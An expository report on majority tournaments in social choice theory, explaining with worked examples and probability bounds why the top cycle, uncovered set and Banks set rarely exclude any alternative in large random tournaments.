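# Why Tournament Solutions Rarely Exclude Alternatives

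## Majority tournaments and how the size of a winner set is measured

A group choosing among three or more alternatives can hold a majority vote on every pair. If no vote is tied, the results form a tournament, which is a set of alternatives (candidates, policies, teams) in which every pair has exactly one winner. A round-robin league without draws also produces a tournament. So does an electorate with an odd number of voters who each rank all the alternatives without ties, because an odd number of votes cannot split evenly. Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, offers many rules for picking the best alternatives from a tournament, but several of the best-known rules pick every alternative in nearly every large tournament.

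### From rankings to a tournament

An alternative that beats every other is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who studied majority voting in the eighteenth century. There can be at most one, since two such alternatives would each have to beat the other. There may also be none. Suppose three voters rank three alternatives abc, bca and cab, best first. Then a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each by two votes to one. The majority preference forms a cycle even though no individual voter's ranking does.

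The rest of the report uses a larger example, with five voters and six alternatives, from Seedig's doctoral thesis *Majority Relations and Tournament Solutions* (2014). Two voters rank the alternatives abcdef; the other three rank them bdfeac, deacfb and cbedfa. The two abcdef voters and the deacfb voter rank a above b, so a beats b 3–2. Everyone except the deacfb voter prefers b to d, so b beats d 4–1. The two abcdef voters prefer a to d, but the other three prefer d, so d beats a 3–2. These three results form a cycle. This table gives the results of all fifteen pairwise comparisons.

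| Alternative | Beats | Loses to | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, c, f | d, e | 3 |
| b | c, d, e, f | a | 4 |
| c | d, e, f | a, b | 3 |
| d | a, e, f | b, c | 3 |
| e | a, f | b, c, d | 2 |
| f | nobody | a, b, c, d, e | 0 |

There is no Condorcet winner. Alternative b comes closest, and would be one if a single voter switched from preferring a to preferring b. Alternative f is a Condorcet loser because it loses to every other alternative.

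The table doesn't show how large each majority was. All five voters prefer d to f, but that entry looks the same as the one for a's 3–2 win over b. Seedig also gives a three-voter electorate, with the rankings abcdef, deabcf and fcbeda, that produces the same table even though all fifteen of its contests end 2–1. A rule that uses only the table has to treat the two electorates alike. Rules that use the margins, such as ranked pairs or the Borda count, belong to a different family.

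McGarvey proved in 1953 that voters who each rank the alternatives in order can produce any tournament by majority rule, however complicated its cycles. *Tournament Solutions*, by Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein, gives the short proof. Given any tournament on n alternatives, the proof adds two voters for each pair in which x beats y. The first ranks x on top, then y, then all the others in some fixed order. The second ranks the others first, in the reverse order, and then x and y at the bottom. The two agree that x is better than y and disagree about every other pair, so their votes cancel on every pair except x and y. Doing this for all n(n−1)/2 pairs takes n(n−1) voters and yields the original tournament, with each majority winning by two votes. This number of voters is even, but adding one more voter with any ranking makes it odd without overturning any majority.

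The recipe calls for 30 voters in the six-alternative example, where three are enough. Later work by Stearns and by Erdős and Moser showed that the number of voters sufficient for every tournament on n alternatives grows only in proportion to n/log n. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026) point out in *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* that the smallest electorate for a given tournament is always odd. With an even number of voters and no ties, every majority leads by at least two votes, so removing any one voter leaves the tournament unchanged.

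A small committee can produce every tournament only when there are few alternatives. Three voters can produce every tournament on up to seven alternatives, but not every tournament on eight. For five voters, the first failure comes somewhere from 13 to 22 alternatives, according to a companion paper, Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026), *Tournaments not inducible by five voters*. A committee of k voters has (n!)^k possible combinations of rankings, while there are 2^(n(n−1)/2) tournaments. For any fixed k, the second number eventually becomes vastly larger than the first, so the committee can produce only a tiny fraction of the tournaments on a long list of alternatives. A theorem about "almost all tournaments" may therefore have little bearing on five people choosing among a hundred options.

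### Rules for picking winners, and the order among them

A tournament solution is a rule that assigns to every tournament a nonempty set of alternatives, the winner set, based only on which alternatives beat which. Relabeling the alternatives must relabel the winners in the same way and change nothing else. The rule returns a set because this requirement can rule out a single winner. In a cycle of three, each alternative beats one and loses to one, so nothing distinguishes them and every tournament solution must pick all three.

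Choosing the Condorcet winner is not a tournament solution, because some tournaments have no Condorcet winner and the winner set would then be empty. *Minimal Stable Sets in Tournaments* (Brandt 2008) presents the field as a search for a replacement. A crude one selects the Condorcet winner when there is one and every alternative otherwise. An even cruder rule selects every alternative in every tournament. That rule is useless, but Brandt and his co-authors observe that it satisfies all three of the standard axioms they single out, including monotonicity (a winner that gains further victories remains a winner). So the axioms by which theorists usually judge rules do not measure whether a rule is selective, meaning that it tends to produce a small winner set. *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions* (2020) makes the same point about its own, longer list of axioms.

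Requiring consistency can even favor rules that exclude few alternatives. Seedig notes that it is easier to choose consistently across different situations if one hardly ever excludes anything. For example, a rule that selects every alternative automatically meets the requirement that results among the losers should not affect who wins, because it has no losers.

Theorists did care about size. Fey, in *Choosing from a Large Tournament*, reports that the literature takes "smaller is better" for granted, and that the wish for ever smaller winner sets drove much of the research. But what researchers compared was almost always one rule with another. They asked whether the winner set of one rule lies inside the winner set of another in every tournament, in which case the first rule is finer. Three rules form the backbone of this order:

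- The top cycle contains every alternative that can reach each of the others by a path of wins of any length (x beats y, y beats z, and so on).
- The uncovered set rests on a relation between two alternatives: x covers y if x beats y and also beats everything that y beats. The set contains the alternatives that no other covers. Equivalently, it contains those that reach every other in at most two wins.
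- The Banks set rests on chains. A chain is a set of alternatives among which the wins contain no cycle, so that one can list them in order, each beating all those below it. An alternative belongs to the Banks set if it stands at the top of some chain to which nothing can be added.

The Banks set lies inside the uncovered set, and the uncovered set lies inside the top cycle. The second inclusion holds because a path of at most two wins is a path of wins. To prove the first, suppose y covers x, and take any chain with x at the top. Everything below x in the chain loses to x and therefore also to y. Since y beats x as well, y can be added to the top of the chain. So no chain headed by x is complete, and x is not in the Banks set.

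The Copeland set, which contains the alternatives with the most wins, lies inside the uncovered set by a similar argument, because if y covers x, then y has all of x's wins and at least one more. In the six-alternative example, the top cycle is everything except f, the uncovered set is a, b and d, and the Copeland set is b alone. Manurangsi and Suksompong (2021) note in *Generalized Kings and Single-Elimination Winners in Random Tournaments* that the Slater and Markov sets, two other rules based on scores, also lie inside the uncovered set. The minimal covering set does too, and it contains the bipartisan set. Some rules are not ordered by inclusion. The Banks and Copeland sets, for example, can be disjoint, and Seedig cites a result of Hudry that the smallest such tournament has 13 alternatives.

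Knowing that one winner set contains another says little about how large either is. The uncovered set is always contained in the top cycle, but this would be true even if both always included every alternative. Fey found that hardly anyone had asked how large the sets are in absolute terms. The exception he names is Miller, who remarked in 1980 that the top cycle may include every alternative, so that the possible decisions are "not narrowed down at all."

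If a tournament has a Condorcet winner, every rule in the backbone selects only that alternative, even from a thousand. It is just as easy to build a tournament of that size in which the same rules select every alternative. Individual examples therefore don't show which outcome is typical, and determining that requires a probability model.

### Three ways to draw a tournament at random

The simplest model is the uniform random model, in which an independent fair coin toss decides the winner of each pair. All 2^(n(n−1)/2) tournaments on n alternatives are equally likely; for six alternatives there are 32,768. Most of the exact theorems use this model, but it is unlike most real contests, in which some competitors are better than others.

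The Condorcet random model ranks the alternatives from strongest to weakest and lets the weaker one win each pair independently with the same probability p, where p is at most 1/2. When p is below 1/2, tournaments close to that ranking are more likely. If the ranking in the six-alternative example is a, b, c, d, e, f, its table contains two upsets, the wins of d and e over a, and thirteen expected results. With p = 0.2, that table has probability 0.2² × 0.8¹³, or about 0.0022, which is about seventy times its probability under fair coins.

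Saile and Suksompong (2018), in *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments*, find this model still too rigid, for two reasons. A very strong team should beat a very weak one more reliably than a fairly strong team beats a fairly weak one, but here both have the same chance. Sport also has "bogey teams", weak sides that regularly beat a particular stronger one, which no single order of strength can express. They instead use the generalized random model, in which each pair has its own win probability, anywhere between p and 1 − p, and no order of strength need exist. They still assume that the pairs are independent and that each contest involves a minimum of luck.

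The uniform random model is the Condorcet random model with p = 1/2, and the Condorcet random model is a special case of the generalized model with the same p. Manurangsi and Suksompong explain that a proof that a rule keeps every alternative under the generalized model therefore also holds under the Condorcet model, while an example in which the rule excludes an alternative under the Condorcet model is also a counterexample for the generalized model. In both the Condorcet and generalized models, p may shrink as n grows, and much of the research concerns how fast it can shrink before a rule begins to exclude alternatives.

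The independence assumption excludes tournaments that come from random voter rankings. A voter who ranks a above b and b above c must also rank a above c, so the pairs are not independent and these tournaments need separate treatment.

All the results concern events that happen "with high probability", meaning that their probability tends to 1 as the number of alternatives, n, tends to infinity. Under the uniform random model, this is equivalent to the event happening "in almost all tournaments". Because this is a statement about a limit, it is not enough by itself to determine whether the event is likely with, for example, ten alternatives.

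### Counting exceptions

How does one prove that a rule excludes nobody? The usual tool is the first-moment method. Let Y be the number of exceptions in a random tournament, for instance the number of alternatives that the rule leaves out. The expected value of Y is

P(Y = 1) + 2·P(Y = 2) + 3·P(Y = 3) + …

and this is at least P(Y = 1) + P(Y = 2) + P(Y = 3) + …, which is the probability of having any exception at all. So the chance of an exception is never greater than the expected number of exceptions. If the expected number tends to zero, so does the chance that there is even one.

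The expected number of exceptions is easy to compute because it is the sum, over all n alternatives, of the probability that each one is an exception. This sum is correct even when the exceptions depend on one another, as they nearly always do in a tournament because one alternative's win is another's loss.

Under the uniform random model, a given alternative is a Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats all n − 1 others, with probability 1/2^(n−1). The expected number of Condorcet winners is therefore n/2^(n−1), which is 0.75 for three alternatives, about 0.19 for six, about 0.02 for ten and about 0.00004 for twenty. Since there is never more than one Condorcet winner, the expected number equals the probability of having one, so the bound is exact. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner among a large number* (2022) also uses this equality for electorates with randomly chosen rankings.

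By symmetry, the figures for Condorcet losers are the same. A rule that discards only a Condorcet loser therefore discards an alternative in about one tournament in fifty when there are ten alternatives, and almost never when there are twenty. Even with six alternatives, a Condorcet loser such as f in the example is somewhat unusual.

Differences in strength between alternatives change these numbers considerably when n is small. Under the Condorcet random model with p = 0.2, a set of ten alternatives has a Condorcet winner with probability about 0.18, nine times the probability with fair coins. The probability still tends to zero as n grows, though more slowly than with fair coins, and is about 0.00002 at fifty alternatives.

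The method works in only one direction. A large expected number of exceptions does not prove that exceptions are likely, because a few tournaments with very many exceptions can keep the average high.

Fey proved that in almost all tournaments the Banks set includes every alternative, so the same is true of the uncovered set and the top cycle, which contain it. He warns readers to mind the order of the quantifiers. Proving that nearly every tournament has no excluded alternative is stronger than proving that a rule picks most of the alternatives, or that any given alternative is very likely to be included.

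A rule can keep nearly every alternative on average and still exclude at least one in most tournaments. Suppose a rule leaves out each of n alternatives with probability 1/n. With a thousand alternatives, it excludes one on average and keeps 99.9 percent of them, and the share it keeps tends to 100 percent as n grows. But if the exclusions were independent, the winner set would include every alternative in only about 37 percent of tournaments, even for large n. The first-moment method can rule out exclusions only if the chance of leaving out a given alternative falls faster than 1/n, so that n times that chance goes to zero.

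Fey's theorem also allows exceptions. For every n, some tournaments have a Condorcet winner, and the Banks set then contains only that winner. These tournaments do not contradict the theorem because they make up only n/2^(n−1) of all tournaments.

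## The top cycle: winners through chains of victories

The top cycle contains every alternative that can reach each of the others by a chain of victories. Call a set of alternatives dominant if each of its members beats everything outside it. Equivalently, the top cycle is the smallest nonempty dominant set. A smallest one exists because one of any two dominant sets always contains the other. If neither did, some x would be only in the first and some y only in the second, and each would have to beat the other, which is impossible.

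The two definitions pick out the same alternatives. No outsider can reach a member of the smallest dominant set, because at some step on the path an outsider would have to beat a member. So any alternative that reaches all the others belongs to the set. Conversely, let x be a member, and let R contain x and everything x can reach. Nothing in R beats an alternative outside R, or x could reach that alternative too. If there were any alternatives outside R, they would therefore beat everything in R and form a dominant set without x. But every dominant set contains the smallest one, and x with it, so x must reach every other alternative.

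In the six-alternative example, the top cycle contains every alternative except f. Alternative a beats b, b beats c, c beats d, d beats e, and e beats a, so each of the five can reach the other four, and all five beat f. Camion proved in 1959 that any top cycle with more than one member contains a cycle like this one, which passes through every member once. Alternative e wins only two of its five contests and reaches d in three steps, since e beats a, a beats b, and b beats d.

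Brandt and colleagues describe a fast way to compute the top cycle. It starts with the alternatives that have the most wins, then repeatedly adds any alternative that beats one already in the set. In the example, b starts the set with four wins. Then a enters because it beats b, d and e enter because they beat a, and c enters because it beats d. Nothing else beats a member, so the process stops. The starting alternatives must belong to the top cycle because its members always have more wins than outsiders. If the top cycle has k members, each beats all n − k outsiders, while an outsider can beat at most the n − k − 1 other outsiders. The running time is linear in the number of pairwise results, so it grows roughly as n².

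### What speaks for the rule, and what it lets in

The top cycle excludes an alternative only on strong evidence, because every winner has beaten it. The rule is monotonic, meaning that a winner remains a winner if it gains another victory, because its paths to the other alternatives survive. Deleting a loser doesn't change the set of winners, because no path between two winners passes through a loser. Brandt and colleagues list a stronger property of the rule, stability. Given two overlapping lists of alternatives, a stable rule selects the same set from both exactly when it selects that set from the combined list. The top cycle also resists some forms of strategic voting.

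The drawback is that the top cycle can include weak alternatives, even ones that every voter ranks below some other alternative. For example, inserting a new alternative d directly below c in the three voters' rankings abc, bca and cab gives abcd, bcda and cdab. All three voters prefer c to d. But d beats a by two votes to one, a beats b, and b beats c, so d is in the top cycle because it has a chain of victories to every other alternative.

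Miller complained in 1980 that the top cycle may not narrow the choice at all. Moon and Moser (1962) had already proved, in *Almost all tournaments are irreducible*, that in large random tournaments it normally excludes nothing. Their five-page note is pure mathematics, with no mention of voting. They call a tournament irreducible if its only dominant set is the whole set of alternatives, which means that the top cycle contains every alternative.

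### Fair coins: almost always everybody

Suppose an independent fair coin decides every contest. The top cycle leaves something out exactly when some set of k alternatives, with k between 1 and n − 1, beats all n − k others. That takes k(n − k) contests all going the right way, which has probability 2^(−k(n−k)). There are C(n,k) sets of size k, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The chance that the top cycle leaves anything out is therefore at most

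C(n,1)·2^(−(n−1)) + C(n,2)·2^(−2(n−2)) + … + C(n,n−1)·2^(−(n−1)).

Nearly all of this sum comes from its first and last terms. With ten alternatives, a single alternative must win nine contests to beat all outsiders, a pair must win sixteen, and a set of five must win twenty-five. There are more sets of intermediate size, but far too few to offset the extra contests each must win. The ten single alternatives contribute 0.0195 to the sum, the 45 pairs 0.0007, and the 252 sets of five less than 0.00001.

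The first term is the chance of a Condorcet winner and the last is the chance of a Condorcet loser. Their sum is n·2^(2−n), which is 0.04 for ten alternatives and under 0.0001 for twenty. Moon and Moser show that for 13 or more alternatives, each of the n − 3 terms in between is smaller than 1/(n·2^(n−1)), so their sum is less than 1/2^(n−1). They prove that for 14 or more alternatives, the true probability of an exclusion differs from n·2^(2−n) by less than 1/2^(n−1), and they report that direct calculation indicates this holds for eight or more.

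They also give an exact formula. Write P(n) for the probability that the top cycle is everything. For the top cycle to consist of exactly j of the n alternatives, those j must beat all the others, and within the group each must be able to reach the rest. The two conditions involve different contests, so their probabilities multiply, and the chance of a top cycle of size j is

C(n,j) · P(j) · 2^(−j(n−j)).

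(Moon and Moser apply this to the bottom group of the tournament, but with fair coins the top and bottom are interchangeable.) P(n) is 1 minus the sum of these chances over every j below n. Starting from P(1) = 1, one can compute P(n) for each larger n in turn and obtain the whole distribution of sizes.

| Alternatives | One winner | All but one | Everything | Any other size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
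| 6 | 18.8% | 10.0% | 68.1% | 3.2% |
| 8 | 6.3% | 5.0% | 88.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 1.8% | 96.2% | 0.07% |
| 20 | 0.004% | 0.004% | 99.99% | under 0.001% |

So with fair coins, the top cycle is close to an all-or-nothing rule. It selects the Condorcet winner if there is one, drops a Condorcet loser, and otherwise hardly ever excludes anything. A shortlist of three out of ten, which a committee might hope for, occurs about once in 70,000 tournaments.

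Later work sharpened the estimate. Wright computed the first few terms of an expansion in 1970, and Monteil and Nurligareev (2022), in *Asymptotics for connected graphs and irreducible tournaments*, found all of them. The expansion begins

P(n) = 1 − n·2^(2−n) + C(n,2)·2^(4−2n) − …

The positive term is needed because n·2^(2−n) double-counts tournaments that have both a Condorcet winner and a Condorcet loser. The chance of having both is exactly C(n,2)·2^(4−2n). A pair that beats everyone else needs no term of its own, because one member beats the other and is therefore already counted as a Condorcet winner. For ten alternatives, the correction lowers the chance that the top cycle excludes an alternative from 3.91 to 3.84 percent, which matches the exact value to two decimals. Monteil and Nurligareev show that the later coefficients also come from counting small tournaments, according to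 whether they are irreducible or split into two irreducible blocks.

### Unequal strength: how rare can upsets be?

A clear winner is least likely when fair coins decide the pairwise comparisons, but the top cycle can remain large even when upsets are rare. Saile and Suksompong report a 1996 result by Łuczak, Ruciński and Gruszka on the Condorcet random model, where a weaker alternative beats a stronger one with probability p. With n alternatives, the top cycle contains all of them with high probability as long as p shrinks more slowly than 1/n. An upset rate of one percent is therefore enough with a thousand alternatives.

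With high probability, the strongest alternative reaches every other in at most two wins, and every alternative reaches the weakest in at most two. It remains to show that the weakest can reach the strongest. If p shrinks more slowly than 1/n, the expected number of upsets by the weakest alternative, about pn, grows without limit, and so does the expected number against the strongest. The weakest can therefore almost surely reach the strongest in four wins. So any alternative can reach any other by going through the weakest and then the strongest.

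At p = c/n, for a constant c, the upsets at each end stop multiplying. The strongest alternative beats all the others with probability (1 − c/n)^(n−1), which tends to e^(−c), and the weakest loses to all the others with the same probability. For the top cycle to be everything, the strongest must lose at least once and the weakest must win at least once. These two events are nearly independent, because only one contest involves both alternatives. In the limit nothing else can go wrong, and Łuczak, Ruciński and Gruszka found that the chance of a full top cycle tends to

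(1 − e^(−c))².

The probability that the top cycle includes every alternative is about 40 percent for c = 1, 90 percent for c = 3 and 99 percent for c = 5. Saile and Suksompong simulated 10,000 tournaments of each size with p = 1/n and found that the frequency settled at the predicted 40 percent. In a league of 20 teams, p = 1/20 means nine or ten upsets in 190 matches on average. The top cycle includes the whole league in roughly two such seasons out of five, even though most fans would think the season had sorted the teams rather well.

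Two other outcomes are possible at c = 1. With probability about 37 percent, the strongest alternative is a Condorcet winner and the only member of the top cycle. With probability about 23 percent, the strongest has lost to at least one other alternative but the weakest has beaten none, and the rule excludes only one or a few alternatives from the bottom of the order. So even at the threshold, the top cycle is very unlikely to be of intermediate size, with more than one alternative but far from all of them.

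This calculation also shows why the bound is tight. When p = c/n, the chance of a single winner stays near e^(−c) as n grows, so a full top cycle can't become nearly certain. When p shrinks faster than 1/n, the chance of a single winner tends to 1. Saile and Suksompong show that the same threshold holds for a crude rule that selects the Condorcet winner if there is one and every alternative otherwise. At c = 1, that rule keeps every alternative in 63 percent of large tournaments, while the top cycle does so in 40 percent.

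### Why a strict order of strength is the worst case

The proof just described relies on a single order of strength. Saile and Suksompong prove the same 1/n threshold for the generalized random model, which does not require such an order. Because they cannot route paths through a strongest and a weakest alternative, they return to the sum over sets that might beat all outsiders and ask which win probabilities make it largest.

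The sum is linear in each pair's probability when the others are held fixed, so it reaches its maximum when each probability is either p or 1 − p. Every contest then has a favorite that wins with probability 1 − p, and the remaining step is to find the pattern of favorites that makes the sum largest.

With three alternatives, the top cycle excludes something only when there is a Condorcet winner, an alternative that beats both others. Suppose the underdog wins each pairwise comparison with probability p = 0.1. If the favorites follow a strict order, the strongest, middle and weakest alternatives beat both others with probabilities 0.81, 0.09 and 0.01, so the chance of an exclusion is 0.91. If the favorites form a cycle, each alternative is the favorite once and the underdog once, so the chance is 3 × 0.09 = 0.27. An exclusion is therefore more than three times as likely with a strict order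 as with a cycle.

In general, a set's chance of beating all outsiders depends on its size and on the total of its members' counts, where an alternative's count is the number of contests it enters as the favorite. Each extra unit in that total multiplies the chance by (1 − p)/p, which is nine when p = 0.1. Uneven counts therefore produce a larger sum of chances than even ones, because the sets with high totals gain more than the sets with low totals lose. No pattern of favorites is more uneven than a strict order, whose counts are n − 1, n − 2 and so on down to 0. For every j, its j largest counts add up to at least as much as the j largest counts of any other pattern, while the overall totals are equal. This relation between two lists is called majorization.

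Karamata's inequality states that if one list majorizes another, then the sum of any convex function over its entries is at least as large. This is enough for sets of one alternative. For larger sets, Saile and Suksompong also prove that when one list majorizes another, the list of all sums of k entries from the first majorizes the corresponding list from the second. The strict order is therefore the worst case for every set size, in the sense that it maximizes the sum of the convex function. That sum is only an upper bound on the probability of an exclusion, but this is enough for the theorem.

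Evaluating the sum for a strict order gives an explicit bound. If there are n alternatives and every win probability is at least c/n, with c at least 10 and n at least 4c, the probability that the top cycle excludes any alternative is at most 16c·e^(−c/2). For a thousand alternatives, each with at least a 2 percent chance of winning any given contest, c is 20 and the bound is about 1.5 percent. This bound is very loose under the Condorcet random model, where the limiting formula for c = 20 gives a probability of less than one in a hundred million.

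A more direct calculation works when p is of order log n/n, and the majorization argument removes the logarithm. An alternative that is the favorite in all its contests goes unbeaten with probability near e^(−pn). The direct calculation allows all n alternatives this probability at once, which gives n·e^(−pn), and this is small only if pn exceeds log n. But two alternatives can't both be the favorite when they meet, and the comparison with a strict order accounts for this.

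*Cycles and matchings in randomly perturbed digraphs and hypergraphs* (2015) starts with an arbitrary tournament and reverses some of its results at random. A strict order is again the "obvious" worst case. An alternative at the end of the order takes part in only n − 1 of the n(n−1)/2 contests, so the number of random reversals must grow faster than n before one is almost certain to involve it.

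Saile and Suksompong's theorem does not cover voters with consistent rankings, but Bell reached the same conclusion in 1981 for large electorates with random rankings. McKelvey found in 1976 that when voters choose among points in several dimensions, the top cycle is almost always the entire space. Saile and Suksompong also tested a "gap model," in which the favorite's advantage grows with the distance between the two alternatives in the order of strength. In its most extreme version, the strongest alternative is certain to beat the weakest, so the theorem does not apply. The top cycle still included every alternative in nearly all of the larger simulated tournaments. Neighbors in the order have almost even chances against each other, and the strongest alternative has many near neighbors, so its chance of winning every contest is about 9 percent with ten alternatives and 0.4 percent with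 twenty.

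## The uncovered set: winners within two steps

The top cycle includes weak alternatives because it requires only that a member have a path of wins, of any length, to every other alternative. The uncovered set requires a path of one or two wins. Fishburn (1977) and Miller (1980) proposed it independently, and Brandt and colleagues trace it to a notion that Gillies used in game theory in 1959. Graph theorists call its members kings. Maurer (1980), in *The King Chicken Theorems*, applied the word to the pecking order of a flock, which is also a tournament.

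### Covering and the two-step test

One alternative covers another if it beats that alternative and everything that alternative beats. In the six-alternative example, b covers c because it beats c as well as d, e and f, the only alternatives c beats. Similarly, d covers e because it beats e as well as a and f, the only alternatives e beats. Alternative f has no wins, so all five others cover it. Nothing covers a, b or d, so the uncovered set is {a, b, d}.

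Alternative c is not in the uncovered set, even though it has three wins, as many as a and d. Alternative a is in the set because it beats b, and b beats both d and e, the only alternatives that beat a.

An alternative x fails to reach another alternative y within two wins exactly when y covers x. If x beats y, then x reaches y in one win, and y can't cover x. If y beats x, then x reaches y in two wins exactly when x beats some z that beats y. If no such z exists, y beats everything that x beats, which means that y covers x. In the example, c needs three wins to reach b (c beats d, d beats a, a beats b), and e needs three to reach d.

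Every tournament has a king, since, as *From Donkeys to Kings in Tournaments* restates, an alternative with the most wins is always one. No tournament has exactly two kings. To see why, suppose x has lost at least once, and let w be an alternative with the most wins within the group that beats x. Then w reaches the rest of the group within two wins, beats x, and through x reaches everything that x beats. So w is a king, and any alternative that has lost has lost to a king. If there were just two kings, the one that beat the other would have lost to no king. It would therefore be unbeaten, but an unbeaten alternative is the only king, which contradicts there being two.

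The uncovered set also guarantees that no winner is ranked below the same other alternative by every voter. Suppose every voter prefers x to y. Any voter who ranks y above z must then rank x above z too, so x beats everything that y beats, and x covers y. The top cycle lacks this guarantee, and it included d in the rankings abcd, bcda and cdab even though every voter prefers c to d. Brandt and colleagues cite a 2014 result of Brandt and Geist that the uncovered set is the largest tournament solution with this guarantee. A committee that insists on it has to use the uncovered set or a rule whose winners always lie inside it.

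Computing the uncovered set takes longer than computing the top cycle but is still easy. A table M represents the tournament, with a 1 wherever the row alternative beats the column alternative and a 0 elsewhere. The entry of M² in row x and column y is the number of alternatives that lose to x and beat y. So x is a king exactly when every other alternative has a nonzero entry in x's row of M or M². In the example, c's entry for b is zero in both tables, so c is not a king. The fastest known method of matrix multiplication takes time of order n^2.38, compared with n² for the top cycle.

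### Fair coins: two steps are nearly always enough

Under the uniform random model, a direct calculation shows how often one alternative covers another. For x to fail to reach y within two wins, y must beat x, which has probability 1/2. In addition, none of the other n − 2 alternatives may provide a link. A given z links x to y if x beats z and z beats y, which has probability 1/4, so z fails to do so with probability 3/4. These events involve different contests and are independent, so the probability of failure is

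½ · (3/4)^(n−2).

There are n(n−1) ordered pairs, and the expected number of failures is therefore

n(n−1)/2 · (3/4)^(n−2).

The power of 3/4 shrinks exponentially while the number of pairs grows only as n², so the expected number of failures tends to zero. By the first-moment method, the uncovered set then includes every alternative in almost all tournaments.

The number of failures can exceed the number of excluded alternatives, because several alternatives may cover the same one. An alternative with d wins is a king if each of the n − 1 − d alternatives that beat it loses to at least one of the d it beats. This has probability (1 − 2^(−d))^(n−1−d). Averaging over the possible values of d then gives the average number excluded, shown in the last column below.

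| Alternatives | Expected number of failures | Average number excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 16 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 30 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

With ten alternatives, the uncovered set still excludes more than a quarter of them on average, while the top cycle excludes any in only about 4 percent of tournaments. With fifty alternatives, the uncovered set excludes any in only about one tournament in a thousand.

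Maurer proved the limit result in 1980, almost three decades before Fey derived it from the stronger theorem about the Banks set. Maurer's article grew out of questions from Princeton students in Maurer's class about an old application of graph theory to chickens. Manurangsi and Suksompong quote the article's account of the discovery. A student wrote a program that generated 100 random flocks of 16 chickens each and counted the kings. Every flock had at least 8 kings, and most had at least 14. Maurer had expected a single king to be rare, but was shocked that flocks made up entirely of kings were common. The student's count is consistent with the table, in which an average of 1.6 chickens are excluded, leaving 14.4 kings.

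Saile and Suksompong ran a larger test, with 10,000 random tournaments for each of several sizes between 5 and 100 alternatives. With fair coins, the uncovered set included everything in nearly all tournaments from about 50 alternatives upward. The top cycle did so at much smaller sizes. At intermediate sizes, the average number of kings can be high even though the rule often excludes something. With 20 alternatives, the uncovered set keeps about 95 percent of them on average, but Manurangsi and Suksompong found that it kept all 20 in only 46 percent of their simulated tournaments.

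All this assumes that the contests are independent. The uncovered set is much more selective when voters judge policies by their distance from an ideal point.

### Applying the rule to its own winners

If one round leaves too many winners, an obvious remedy is to discard the losers and compute the uncovered set again among those that remain. This can help because covering depends on who else is present. Brandt and colleagues give an example with five alternatives, here numbered 1 to 5:

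- 1 beats 2, 3 and 5
- 2 beats 3 and 4
- 3 beats 4 and 5
- 4 beats 1 and 5
- 5 beats 2

The first round removes only alternative 5, because 1 covers it. Alternative 3 survives that round because it beats 5, which beats 2. Once 5 is gone, alternative 3 can no longer reach 2 within two wins, so the second round removes it. The remaining three alternatives form a cycle, so the process stops.

Removing covered alternatives repeatedly until no more drop out gives the iterated uncovered set. Repeating a rule in this way often destroys monotonicity, so an alternative may drop out of the winner set because it gained a victory. In large random tournaments, repetition also excludes no more alternatives. If the first round removes no alternatives, the second starts from the same tournament and removes none either. The iterated uncovered set therefore includes every alternative exactly when the uncovered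 set does, so every result below about when the uncovered set includes everything holds for both.

### How rare upsets must be

With unequal strengths, the top cycle includes every alternative until the upset probability p falls to about 1/n. The uncovered set starts excluding alternatives at a much higher p. Under the Condorcet random model, the weakest of n alternatives has about pn wins, and the strongest has about pn losses. For the top cycle it is enough that both numbers are large, because a longer path can then lead from the weakest to the strongest. A two-step path needs a single alternative that loses to the weakest and beats the strongest. The expected number of these is about p²n, which is large only if p is well above 1/√n.

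Saile and Suksompong prove that the threshold is of order √(log n/n), where log is the natural logarithm. Their proof that everyone is safe above it is a small change to the fair-coin calculation. Under the generalized random model, x beats z with probability at least p, and z beats y with probability at least p, so z links x to y with probability at least p². The probability that x fails to reach y is therefore at most

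(1 − p²)^(n−2) ≤ e^(−p²(n−2)).

If p = c·√(log n/n), the right-hand side is about n^(−c²). There are fewer than n² ordered pairs, so the expected number of failures is at most about n^(2−c²), which tends to zero when c > √2. At c = √2, p is 0.30 for 100 alternatives and 0.12 for 1,000.

For the other direction, they take a strict order of strength in which no upset has probability above 0.6·√(log n/n), and show that some strong alternative almost surely covers the weakest one. The weakest has at most about 0.61·√(n log n) wins, and with high probability none of them is over the strongest n^0.49 alternatives. Each of these strong alternatives then covers the weakest if it also beats everything the weakest beats, which has probability at least n^(−0.46). Since there are n^0.49 of them, the expected number that cover the weakest is at least about n^0.03, which tends to infinity. Their contests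 are independent, so at least one of them almost surely covers the weakest.

The power n^0.03 grows very slowly, reaching 1,000 only when n is 10^100. In practice the effect appears at much smaller n. Saile and Suksompong simulated tournaments of 50 to 1,000 alternatives at both constants. The uncovered set included every alternative in almost all tournaments with c = √2, and excluded at least one in almost all tournaments with c = 0.6. For 100 alternatives, those constants correspond to upset probabilities of 0.30 and 0.13.

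A closer count under the Condorcet random model suggests that the turning point is at c = 1. The upper bound treats every pair as if it were the weakest and the strongest alternative. But an alternative some way above the bottom beats most of those below it, and each of these wins gives it another possible two-step route. The dangerous pairs are those that match one of the roughly 1/p weakest alternatives with one of the roughly 1/p strongest, so there are about 1/p² of them instead of n². Since 1/p² is of order n/log n, the expected number of failures is of order n^(1−c²)/log n.

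For 100 alternatives, c = 1 corresponds to p = 0.215. Summing the exact probabilities gives an expected number of failures of 0.004 at p = 0.30, 0.46 at p = 0.215 and 5.3 at p = 0.16. Manurangsi and Suksompong's simulations show the transition in the same place. At p = 0.16, only 4 percent of their tournaments had no excluded alternative.

### When upsets depend on the difference in strength

Saile and Suksompong also tested the uncovered set in their gap model, where the stronger of two alternatives wins with probability

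0.5 + (0.5 − p)·g.

Here g is the distance between the two alternatives in the order of strength, divided by the largest possible distance. Only the contest between the strongest and weakest alternatives has an upset probability as low as p.

Manurangsi and Suksompong found that in this model the rule stopped being selective at every setting they tried, including those at which it had excluded alternatives under the Condorcet model. Even when p was 0, so that the weakest alternative could never beat the strongest, the share of tournaments in which every alternative was a king approached 100 percent as n grew. With more than 60 alternatives, nearly all of them were kings, whatever the value of p.

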